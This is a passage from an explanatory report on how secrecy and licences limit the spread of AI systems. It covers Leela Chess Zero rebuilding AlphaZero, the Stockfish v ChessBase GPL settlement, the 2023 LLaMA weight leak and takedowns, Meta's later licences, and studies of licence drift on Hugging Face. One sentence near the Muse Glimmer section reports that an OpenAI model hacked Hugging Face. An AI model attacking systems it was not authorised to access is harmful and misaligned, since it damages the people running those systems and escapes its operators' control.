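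The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a number that predicts the result of the game, v. A search program uses both to look ahead, and arrives at better move probabilities, π, because it has followed the moves further. AlphaZero plays itself in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

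(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The last term discourages very large weights, and the constant c controls how strongly it does so. The improved network then plays the next games, which improves the search.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train its network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match between them, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest.

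DeepMind released neither the program nor its weights. But Albert Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*, treated the paper as an open invitation to build another one. (He wrote for the German chess software company ChessBase and should not be confused with David Silver of DeepMind. He returns later in a different role.)

### What the volunteers had to supply

The most obvious gap was computing power. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who writes chess and Go programs, estimated that his own strong computer would need about 1,700 years to replicate DeepMind's games, according to a post by the Leela Chess Zero (2018) project. That seems high for chess. The same post equates one of DeepMind's chips with about ten good gaming graphics cards, and DeepMind later said the chess training took nine hours. On those figures, a single card would need about 51 years, which is still far too long for one person.

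Pascutto divided the work among volunteers. He started Leela Zero, a Go program, and their home computers played its training games and sent them to a central server. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, then adapted Leela Zero to chess as Leela Chess Zero. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists the chess program as GPL software.

Linscott was discussing a first version on a chess programming forum by January 2018, about a month after DeepMind's paper. It played very badly. In a training game he posted, White marched the king into the open and was checkmated on move eight (Jhoravi, Shawul and colleagues, 2018, *Announcing lczero*). He was still using a search setting left over from Go. The network also learned to draw so well that nearly all the training games became draws, after which it learned little except to predict another draw. Linscott then trained a network on Stockfish's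 games to expose any major bugs in the search (koedem, FWCC and Linscott, *Announcing lczero*). An open engine thus helped people debug their copy of a secret one, though one forum member called this cheating because the program was supposed to learn from its own games.

By late April the public project had been running for about two months and had played 8.2 million games, compared with roughly 44 million for AlphaZero. Linscott told Silver that estimates of the project's strength ranged from 2600 to 2800 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, while Stockfish was rated about 3300. A gap that large predicts that the weaker engine will score between two and five points in a hundred games. Linscott also said that DeepMind's paper had left out a critical change to the part of the network that proposes moves, and that his team had to work out the change for itself.

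Some volunteers contributed far more than others. At times the project had 500 or 600 contributors, and two of them, with access to equipment such as 100 data-centre graphics cards, could add one or two million games a day. By October 2018 those two had left and only about 150 contributors remained, but they still produced about 600,000 games a day, enough to match AlphaZero's 44 million in 73 days. The Leela Chess Zero post also explains how to generate about 315,000 games on a free trial of the cloud service run by Google, whose own laboratory built AlphaZero.

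The computing problem was largely solved by then, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) reports almost six months without progress towards a stronger engine, falling morale and fewer contributors. Then, on 6 December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, announced the full version of their paper. DeepMind still did not release the program or weights, but it published pseudocode, an outline of the training program that people can read but computers can't run. The volunteers went through it to see what they had guessed wrongly, and Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists the differences, some of which are in the table.

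| Setting | Leela before December 2018 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately random moves in training games | Throughout the game | In the first 15 moves only |
| Assumed value of a move the search has not yet tried | Estimated from the position before it | A loss |
| Willingness of the search to try unfamiliar moves | Fixed | Grows as the search goes on |
| Recent games used to train each new network | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

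These were small details, but the random moves alone did a lot of harm. Leela had trained on games in which either side might blunder at any time, so it tended to overrate drawn endgames, as if the opponent would eventually make a mistake. Its developers thought this setting was the main cause of its poor endgame play. The text of DeepMind's final paper still described random moves as lasting the whole game, and only the pseudocode showed that they stopped earlier.

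The team spent about eleven days on experiments and concluded that DeepMind's settings were good. The following spring, Leela beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½ in the final of the 15th Top Chess Engine Championship, which ended on 28 May 2019. *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) puts the engines' combined score over their finals at 103 to 97 in Leela's favour, so Leela must have trailed by one point before this match. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a post in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, noted the victory of an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

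### How much the secrecy delayed

Leela won that final a little under 18 months after DeepMind's first paper. If DeepMind had released the program and weights, anyone with suitable hardware could have run AlphaZero the same day, so withholding them did delay others. It is hard to say exactly how long the delay was, because Leela never played AlphaZero, and the Stockfish it beat in 2019 was a newer version than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

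It is also unclear how long the volunteers would have taken without the second paper. They had been stuck for months when DeepMind gave them several answers. But they had already noticed that their search sometimes settled on one move and never switched, and they had been planning a change much like the one DeepMind described. They would probably have found the answers by trial and error, though more slowly. Krakovna was right that a paper alone is hard to work from, but that difficulty gives little protection against several hundred persistent volunteers.

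AlphaZero doesn't show how well determined secrecy could work, because DeepMind was not trying to stop anyone from building a strong chess program. A developer worried about misuse could withhold the method as well as the code. But rivals would still learn something valuable from the announced result alone. Linscott said he was motivated to start because traditional techniques had been beaten for the first time in over 20 years. He knew before he began that the approach worked, so he could treat each failure as a bug in his version.

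Chess suited volunteers particularly well because the rules supply unlimited training data and an indisputable score, and thousands of home computers can play separate games while exchanging little information. Training a large language model takes an enormous amount of text, and the machines usually have to communicate constantly over very fast connections. Amateurs would find that much harder to arrange, though a rich company might not. The section on OpenAI describes how outsiders rebuilt a language model that its developer had withheld.

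### A closed product made from open code

Stockfish's developers published its source code under version 3 of the GPL, so anyone could modify the engine and sell the result, provided that buyers received the licence and could get the source code. Stockfish had 180 listed authors by early 2021, according to *Fat Fritz II and Stockfish*, a blog post on Chess.com.

That February ChessBase began selling an engine called Fat Fritz 2, which it advertised as the new number one. Albert Silver, who had interviewed Linscott three years earlier, created it. Stockfish had by then adopted a small neural network for evaluating positions. Its developers complained in their *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* that the new engine was Stockfish with a different name, a different list of authors, a few changed parameters and a new neural network that ChessBase treated as its own property. Customers received neither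 the licence text nor the source code.

The Stockfish team sent ChessBase a letter demanding that it comply with the licence for Fat Fritz 2 and any other product containing Stockfish code. ChessBase then released a new edition that included the licence and source code. However, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network file on the code-sharing site GitHub was not the one ChessBase sold, and it played less well.

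A second product made the dispute much more serious. ChessBase had been selling Houdini 6, an engine by Robert Houdart, since 2017. Someone anonymously posted what they claimed was its source code on GitHub, and it looked much like Stockfish. *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, published by the free chess website Lichess, reports that a Lichess developer examined the code and found well over 1,000 lines that plainly matched Stockfish's. The code also included instructions for compiling "stockfish". The Stockfish team gave the court evidence that the posted code, once compiled, behaved like the Houdini that ChessBase sold. Lichess was not neutral, since it had joined the Stockfish and Leela teams in publishing *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, but ChessBase later conceded the breach.

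Six weeks after the first letter, which had asked ChessBase to comply, the Stockfish team sent a second letter, about Houdini. The developers told ChessBase that its repeated violations had ended its licence and that it must permanently stop distributing anything derived from Stockfish. They relied on section 8 of the GPL, which allows 30 days to put things right only for a first violation.

ChessBase recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVDs and stopped selling Houdini 6. It did not accept that it had lost the right to distribute Stockfish, so in July 2021 the developers announced in Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* that they had filed suit in Munich. The plaintiffs were two leading Stockfish authors, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet. According to Stockfish's *Public court hearing soon!*, they wanted the court to stop ChessBase from distributing Stockfish in any form and to make it pay their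 legal expenses. They did not seek damages.

### ChessBase's account

Matthias Wüllenweber, who ran ChessBase, admitted the violation in Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview* but described it as an accident. He said the first version of Fat Fritz 2 had tied the new network to the engine in a way that prevented anyone from using the network elsewhere. He called this a clear breach and said the company had rushed to fix it within days. He also regretted boasting on the website and not telling the Stockfish authors about the project beforehand, and said ChessBase would have cancelled it if they had objected. The packaging had always described the engine as based on Stockfish.

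Wüllenweber defended the product itself. Silver had spent nearly a year training a larger network with a different strategy, relying more on existing games by grandmasters and computers. ChessBase had agreed to publish it only if it could beat Stockfish 12, and Wüllenweber took this as a test of originality because "You can't beat something if you clone it." But a copy with one improved part can beat the original and still be mostly a copy.

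He conceded less about Houdini. He thought Houdart had taken ideas from Stockfish but written his own code to express them. This would have mattered legally, because copyright protects code, not the ideas behind it. He also felt that Stockfish's developers were singling out ChessBase while competitors made money from the same engine. The complaint is understandable, but the GPL allows people to make money from Stockfish if they follow the license's terms.

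### The hearing and the settlement

The court held a public hearing on 4 July 2022. The judge made no formal ruling, but according to Lichess she was convinced that Houdini came from Stockfish and said that ChessBase would have to prove otherwise. She also seemed to think that ending the licence was a reasonable response. Peter Doggers likewise reported in *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* that she had confirmed the developers could terminate the licence.

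Joost VandeVondele, who maintained Stockfish, concluded that a few copyright holders could do this without all the others. The same court, the Munich District Court I, had upheld an injunction in 2004 for an individual maintainer of netfilter/iptables, an open-source networking project.

The judge's main difficulty was deciding the scope of an order. A bailiff has to be able to tell what the defendant may not distribute, and Stockfish's code changes constantly, so its developers would have had to specify which versions and parts they meant. The judge urged both sides to settle, and they did before the next hearing, planned for March 2023.

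The Munich regional court (Landgericht München I, 2022) recorded the agreement on 7 November 2022. Both sides agreed that ChessBase had failed to meet its GPL obligations for Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6. ChessBase promised not to distribute Stockfish for one year, whether modified or unmodified, alone or inside another product. Existing customers could still download what they had bought, as long as ChessBase supplied it in accordance with the GPL. The plaintiffs would license Stockfish to ChessBase again after the year if it kept to the ban.

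ChessBase also had eight weeks to create the post of Free Software Compliance Officer and to set up a website listing its products that contained free or open-source software. Anyone would be able to download the source code there if the licence required it. For culpable violations like those in the lawsuit, ChessBase would pay a penalty to the Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that promotes free software. The plaintiffs would set the amount, and a court could review it. ChessBase would not be at fault if a distributor broke the rules against its instructions.

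If ChessBase sold Stockfish again, it had to use the GPL or compatible terms to license any neural network it offered for use with the engine, whether built in or loaded at runtime. ChessBase could pay the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, to check a product, and the plaintiffs would accept its certificate.

The clause on networks matters for AI models because it covers weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright may not protect weights at all. A company could also claim that a separate network file is not part of the engine it works with. The plaintiffs avoided both arguments by getting ChessBase to agree to the clause. But the agreement binds only ChessBase, and the court never decided whether another company could sell a proprietary network for Stockfish.

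FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* calls the result a win for copyleft. The FSFE is the charity that would receive any penalties. Its headline slightly overstates the result, because the plaintiffs had asked for a permanent ban and their legal expenses but got a temporary ban, and each side paid its own lawyers.

### What the licence achieved

The settlement came about 21 months after the launch of Fat Fritz 2. In the first few months, before going to court, the developers got DVDs withdrawn and a product taken off sale. The lawsuit added an admission about Houdini, rules for future products and a commercial nuisance for ChessBase. Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* noted that ChessBase's big holiday product, due on 23 November, would apparently have to ship without the strongest engine available.

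Everyone could still get Stockfish after the ban. ChessBase's customers could download it free from the Stockfish website, and the company's staff could go on studying and running it, because the settlement restricted distribution, not use. ChessBase could also have sold Fat Fritz 2 legally from the start by including the licence and the source code, even though the Stockfish team thought the product nearly worthless and dishonestly advertised. The GPL let Stockfish's developers act against a seller who hid the code, but it was never meant to let them choose who could have the engine.

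The case is therefore encouraging for people who want modified versions to stay open, but much less so for anyone hoping to use a licence to contain a dangerous system, because a group that kept its modified AI to itself would not have broken the GPL.

### Why ChessBase could not ignore the licence

The Stockfish authors had a claim that a court could recognise because people had written the code by hand. Two of them were willing to sue over the parts they had written, and they did not need all 180 authors to join. A developer who publishes only a model's weights may have no such claim. The Stockfish authors were unpaid hobbyists, and the team thanked the chess community for contributing time, advice and money.

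Stockfish's developers could find the violation because ChessBase was selling copies. Critics identified Fat Fritz 2 as a Stockfish derivative almost at once, but the origins of a product on open sale can also stay hidden for a long time. Houdini 6 had been available since 2017, and the decisive evidence came from an anonymous leak of unpublished source code. If ChessBase had kept the engine on its own servers and sold only its analysis of positions, outsiders would have had no program to compare with the leaked code.

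ChessBase also had customers and a reputation in the chess world to lose, and as it was an established company in Hamburg, a German court could easily enforce an order against it. After critics attacked Fat Fritz 2, the company removed the claim of a "new #1 engine" from its website, according to Lichess' *Fat Fritz is not the Only Ripoff*. ChessBase could comply by publishing some source code and giving Stockfish proper credit, and still keep selling chess software, so it had little reason to fight the case to the end.

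A foreign user might share some of these features. Romstad lived in Oslo and Nicolet in Paris, and neither had trouble suing in Munich, so a border alone does not prevent a lawsuit. Enforcement depends on whether the user has assets or customers somewhere that a court can reach. A foreign company that wants to sell in Germany has business there to protect, but a foreign intelligence service does not need German customers, and its government is unlikely to enforce a German order against it.

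A hidden user would share almost none of them. The developers would not know whom to sue and would have no product to buy and inspect. A group planning serious harm with an AI would already be risking prison, so losing distribution rights for a year would hardly worry it.

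## LLaMA: a research-only release that leaked

Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA only to applicants it approved, under a licence that limited them to non-commercial use. A week after the release, in March 2023, somebody published the weights without permission, and Meta had to deal with a great many users it didn't know about.

### What Meta offered

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the model on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta had kept the models small and trained them on a great deal of text so that researchers without huge computers could study them, but the small size would also suit anyone else who obtained a copy. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or beat much larger models in tests, including OpenAI's GPT-3.

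Meta published the code for running LLaMA under the GPL, so anyone could download it, and restricted access only to the weights. It considered each application separately and accepted academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta said it restricted access and chose the model's licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

### The leak

On Friday 3 March, a torrent link to the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. With a torrent, each downloader passes pieces of the file on to others, so no single company hosts it. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub.

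Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. He found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and he downloaded the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. He was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour and told everyone about the link.

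Meta shut the link off within two hours. Presser spent 90 minutes copying the weights to Cloudflare, an internet company whose storage service does not charge for downloads. Sending hundreds of gigabytes to thousands of strangers usually costs a lot of money, which had given large models a little protection. The four models came to 235 gigabytes, according to Presser's download tool (shawwn, in *llama-dl*).

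Presser thought the leaker was someone outside Meta with approved access, and he expected that Meta could identify the person by matching the link in the torrent to its records. Identifying the leaker might have helped Meta punish that person, but it would not have recovered any copies. Meta did not deny the leak in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

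### Taking down the copies

People soon uploaded LLaMA to Hugging Face and GitHub, and Meta asked both sites to remove it. One request concerned a Space, a page on Hugging Face that runs a program for visitors. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted the request publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and invited Meta and the uploader to respond there. Clement Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

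On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent, a firm called OpSec Online sent GitHub Meta's best-known notice, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named Presser's llama-dl repository. A repository is a folder of files that other users can copy, and GitHub calls each copy a fork, even if nobody has changed it. GitHub usually requires a copyright owner to investigate and list each fork, under the policy set out in its *A Better DMCA Process*. But llama-dl and its forks made up more than 100 repositories, and OpSec alleged, after reviewing what it called a representative number of the forks, that all or most infringed as the original did. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

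The figure of 403 removals makes GitHub's takedown look more effective than it was. Presser's repository held a short program and instructions for downloading the weights, which were hosted on Cloudflare. The takedown removed convenient ways to find LLaMA but no copies of the model, and the torrents did not depend on anything GitHub removed.

The instructions survived too. Another server still has a copy of *llama-dl*, and the original page on GitHub later became readable again, though it is unclear when or why. Meta eventually stopped sending notices, as Henderson and Lemley recount. (The section on Claude Code describes takedowns after a leak of source code, which has a firmer claim to copyright.)

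### One bad recipient was enough

Meta's approval process and its licence failed for different reasons. The approval process had the same weakness as the secret shared by a thousand insiders in the earlier calculation, except that Meta knew much less about its applicants than an employer knows about its staff. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, a 95% chance of no leak would have required each person's chance of leaking the weights to be about one in 20,000 or less. Ordinary vetting can't establish that a stranger is that unlikely to leak. Meta also wanted many researchers to have the model, and each approval made a leak more likely.

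Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the model remotely. But then researchers could not have freely examined or retrained the model, which was much of the point of the release.

The licence bound only people who had accepted it, so Meta had to pursue everyone else copy by copy with a doubtful copyright claim. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that this left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to malicious people who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak, similarly predicted that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms and bad actors would ignore them.

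### What people built in the first month

At first many people who ran LLaMA thought it was poor. Presser traced this to the settings Meta's code used for choosing each word, which did nothing to discourage repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. He changed them and found the model's answers close to GPT-3's. Leela's volunteers had also struggled with settings, but they were stuck for months. Presser had the actual weights, so he could see the result of a change immediately.

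The next problem was memory. The four models have about 118 billion parameters in total and take up 235 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 26 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. The 65-billion-parameter model needs about 130 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on the larger version of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip. Storing each parameter less precisely, in one byte, cuts that to 65 gigabytes. Engineers call this quantization, and it usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

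*Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest model on a single A100, and that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. Presser said renting an A100 cost about $2 an hour. LLaMA's users hardly faced the computing barrier that had held up the AlphaZero volunteers, because Meta had already paid for the training.

Researchers also improved the model quickly. LLaMA could continue a piece of text but was bad at following instructions. On 13 March a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version trained to follow them. The team used a method called Self-Instruct, in which an existing language model writes example instructions and answers for training. An encyclopedia article on iiab.live describes the result as comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, at modest cost. A week earlier, Presser had predicted that turning LLaMA into something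 like ChatGPT might take up to two years, but he was thinking of a more elaborate training method than the one Alpaca used.

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers from four American universities made it by training LLaMA further on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared (Hummel and Talcott, *Don't Be Lazy*, 2023). The researchers admitted that it was bad at reasoning and mathematics.

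Both teams respected Meta's terms. The Stanford researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta about releasing them, and the Vicuna team allowed only non-commercial use. They had university posts, published under their own names and might want Meta's cooperation again, so they were much more like ChessBase than like an anonymous downloader. Nobody knows how many people quietly used LLaMA in commercial products.

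Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord. People nicknamed it BasedGPT and got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, Meta had approved his access, and a ban on commercial use does not by itself stop anyone from giving away an offensive chatbot.

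### Predictions of harm

CyberScoop warned that people could easily use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but expected that instructions for explosives or malicious software would require further training, which would take a fair amount of skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more about the wide distribution of such models in general. He argued that nobody fully understood what they could do, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability.

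Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. He thought misusing a language model took talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. But he also described how a criminal might connect one to a telephone and use it to trick grandmothers out of their bank details all day.

The harm clearly traced to the leaked weights is small compared with the worst of these fears. BasedGPT is a documented case of abuse, but by Ortega's account it did not need the leak. No major attack or fraud appears to have been publicly tied to the leaked weights.

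This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Someone who uses LLaMA to write spam on a private computer leaves no record with Meta, and the spam carries no label identifying the model. Meta also released a better successor, Llama 2, that July, so later criminals had little reason to look for the leaked version. LLaMA was probably too weak to help much with the most serious crimes, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen if a much more capable model leaked. One fairly harmless release also does not refute Clark's argument, which was about repeated releases of increasingly powerful systems.

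### From an application form to a use policy

*Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported on 8 March that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak. Meta later released Llama 2 under what it called a community licence, which also allowed commercial use. It has since changed direction more than once.

| Release | Who could get the weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
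| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved applicants | Non-commercial research |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4, 2023–2025 | The public, under Meta's licence | Commercial use for most companies, with a use policy |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Nobody outside Meta | Access through Meta's services |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Anyone | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Anyone | Muse Model License, with limits on free commercial use |

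Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Only a handful of giant competitors are that large. A company that passes the threshold later does not trigger the clause for the version it already has. The threshold protects Meta's business and has almost nothing to do with safety, because criminal groups would fall below it.

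The safety terms are in a separate use policy that the licence incorporates. The policy in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* forbids spam, fake reviews, impersonating people and presenting the model's output as human work. It also requires developers to tell users about any known dangers of their systems. Meta relies partly on tips to find violations, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting them.

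A user who breaks the Llama 3 agreement can lose the licence and must then delete the model, according to *Llama Community License Agreement*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. An established business might well obey, but Meta has no way to check whether a stranger has deleted the model. Meta has acted against at least one identifiable group. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the Heretic project removed its modified Llama models after a legal notice from Meta.

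The policy also bans military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it could not take the model back. Within days it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. This permission mattered to organisations that cared about the terms, but it did nothing to restrict the Chinese researchers.

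### Closed, then partly open again

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, but kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, whose reception had been middling. Meta planned to let selected partners build on the model through a private preview, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that the Muse family would later include open models.

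He kept that promise on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) says Meta distilled it from Muse Spark and licensed it under Apache 2.0, which has neither the user threshold nor the use policy of Llama's licenses. Willison (2026), the programmer who had put LLaMA on his MacBook three years earlier, welcomed the license in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

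Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a 6,500-word essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and presenting American open models as an answer to Chinese ones, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports. He also wrote that Meta would resume open releases now that its new laboratory was "up and running", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. This suggests that the closed period was partly due to the reorganisation of Meta's AI work, although he may have had commercial reasons as well.

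The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also promised to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Those criteria matter more because, according to the newspaper, the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. An incident in July helped the case for open weights. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the site used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

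A much larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Many developers may use it for free under a new licence with limited commercial terms. Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders would hold the weights, and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release. But outsiders can still remove those safeguards by retraining the model.

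Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta still offers its stronger Muse Wonder models only through its own services.

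## Licences that forbid harmful uses: what happens to them on Hugging Face

Like Meta's Llama licences, Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) forbid a list of harmful uses. Nobody can easily observe whether people who run a model privately obey the list, so researchers have mostly measured whether the terms stay attached when other people reuse a model, and by most counts they don't.

### How a Responsible AI Licence works

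In 2022, BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL, and the developers of Stable Diffusion did the same with their text-to-image model. BigScience's licence forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found similar clauses in the terms of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, mention other uses that OpenRAIL licences forbid, such as trying to predict who will commit crimes, or making realistic fakes of people or events without disclosing that they are fake.

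The restrictions also cover modified versions. If an artist retrains Stable Diffusion to draw in a comic-book style and publishes the result, her version has to carry the restrictions, and so does any version someone else makes from hers.

A user who puts a model to a forbidden use loses the licence. For example, an insurer that used a model to predict its customers' health and price their policies would no longer have permission to use it. If the insurer carried on, the developer could sue, but would face the doubts Henderson and Lemley raised about copyright in model weights.

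The developer decides what counts as harm. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, is available only in Chinese and requires users to obey the laws of the People's Republic of China. Licences that forbid harmful uses are older than AI models. A software licence from 2002 required people to use the program "for Good, not Evil", which would be hard for a judge to apply.

McDuff and colleagues put a tool for writing RAILs online in March 2024. It offers ten compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones, and in 14 months people used it to create 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. The most popular clauses concerned deception, law-breaking and malicious software. People were least likely to choose clauses about activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that this may be because people found it hard to imagine how a text generator would lead to either. Developers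 can only specifically forbid the harms they think of, although a general ban on breaking the law would cover many of the others.

### Adoption and second thoughts

RAILs spread quickly at first. Gorwa and Veale cite a count showing that OpenRAIL licences covered 0.54% of the model pages on Hugging Face in late September 2022 and 9.81% four months later. By 2025, McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% of the models with a licence had use restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licences. More than a million of the 1.7 million models they examined had no licence.

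Use restrictions are somewhat more common on popular models. In Chae and colleagues' count of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026, 17.8% had a custom licence with use restrictions. Another 3.4% were Gemma models, for which Google publishes a separate policy on forbidden uses. Permissive licences were about three times as common as these two groups combined. Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, made up 19.2% of the 500.

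Some developers have changed their minds about restrictions. Stable Diffusion began with a RAIL, moved to an open-source licence and then went back to a RAIL. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Anyone who found V3's restrictions inconvenient could therefore switch to R1. (Chae and colleagues report that DeepSeek applies its own restricted agreement to all the models it did not make by distillation. That fits V3, but McDuff and colleagues link to an MIT licence file for R1.)

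The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, first published Dolma, its dataset for training language models, with use restrictions and later moved it to an open-data licence. According to McDuff and colleagues, this enabled the institute to release the OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. Restrictions that pass from one product to the next can be a nuisance for people who intend to honour them. McDuff and colleagues also think developers are uneasy about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

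### From dataset to model to application

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures licence drift, the loss of licence terms as people reuse datasets and models. The researchers collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to 22 April 2025. Some model pages name their training datasets, so the researchers could compare those models' licences with the licences of the datasets.

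To find software that uses the models, they searched GitHub for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, looking in files written in Python, a programming language popular for AI. A name might appear only in a comment, so they checked automatically for code that runs the model. They found 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models, and sorted the licences at every stage into categories. One category, machine-learning licences, covers terms written specially for models, such as RAILs.

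Non-commercial terms carried over from dataset to model 20.7% of the time, meaning that the model had a licence of the same category. Share-alike terms did so only 3.9% of the time, although they require new versions to carry the same or compatible terms. The rates were even lower from model to repository: 6.7% for non-commercial terms, 1.7% for share-alike terms and 0.4% for machine-learning licences. Permissive licences replaced most of these terms. They carried over 82.8% of the time from dataset to model and 91.9% from model to repository.

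Copyleft terms survived the second step more often than the other restrictive terms, at a rate of 25.3%. Programmers have used the GPL for decades and have software that warns them when a component carries it, but they have nothing comparable for licences that ban surveillance.

Jewitt and colleagues also estimated that these changes broke the model's licence in 35.5% of the links between models and repositories. This figure depends heavily on which licences count as compatible. When they used the European Union's table of compatible licences instead of their own, the figure fell to 3.2%, but the European table was designed for ordinary software and does not capture the terms of machine-learning licences. In the researchers' own count, 84.9% of the violations involved a repository with a permissive licence using a model with a machine-learning licence. Without these cases, their rate would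 be about 5%.

### Why a later study found ten times as much survival

In July 2026 the same research group published a higher figure for machine-learning licences, 4.2% instead of 0.4%. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. The 4.2% comes from the 87,639 chains in which the researchers could classify all three licences. One of the models, StarCoder, writes computer code and has a machine-learning licence. Of the 321 applications that use it and have a known licence, 314 have a different kind of licence.

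The difference probably comes from the samples rather than from developers becoming more careful. The later study covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and its 4.2% figure excludes every chain with an unlicensed dataset, model or application. The 2025 audit counted each link between a model and a repository, whereas the later study counts chains, so it can count the same link once for every dataset behind the model. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 declared datasets and 1,656 applications, so its 1,656 links could supply up to 34,776 chains. A few popular models with many datasets can therefore shift the average considerably. Copyleft also survived more often in this sample, at 39.0%, which suggests that the method matters more than any new respect for RAILs.

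Missing licences were a bigger problem than changed ones. In 62.3% of the chains, the dataset, model or application had no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with the owner. People further along the chain often add their own licence label. For instance, one of Meta's image-recognition models has an Apache 2.0 label, although its training images, ImageNet-1K, have no declared licence. A user who checks only the model's page would not see that the licence for the images is missing.

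### When one model descends from another

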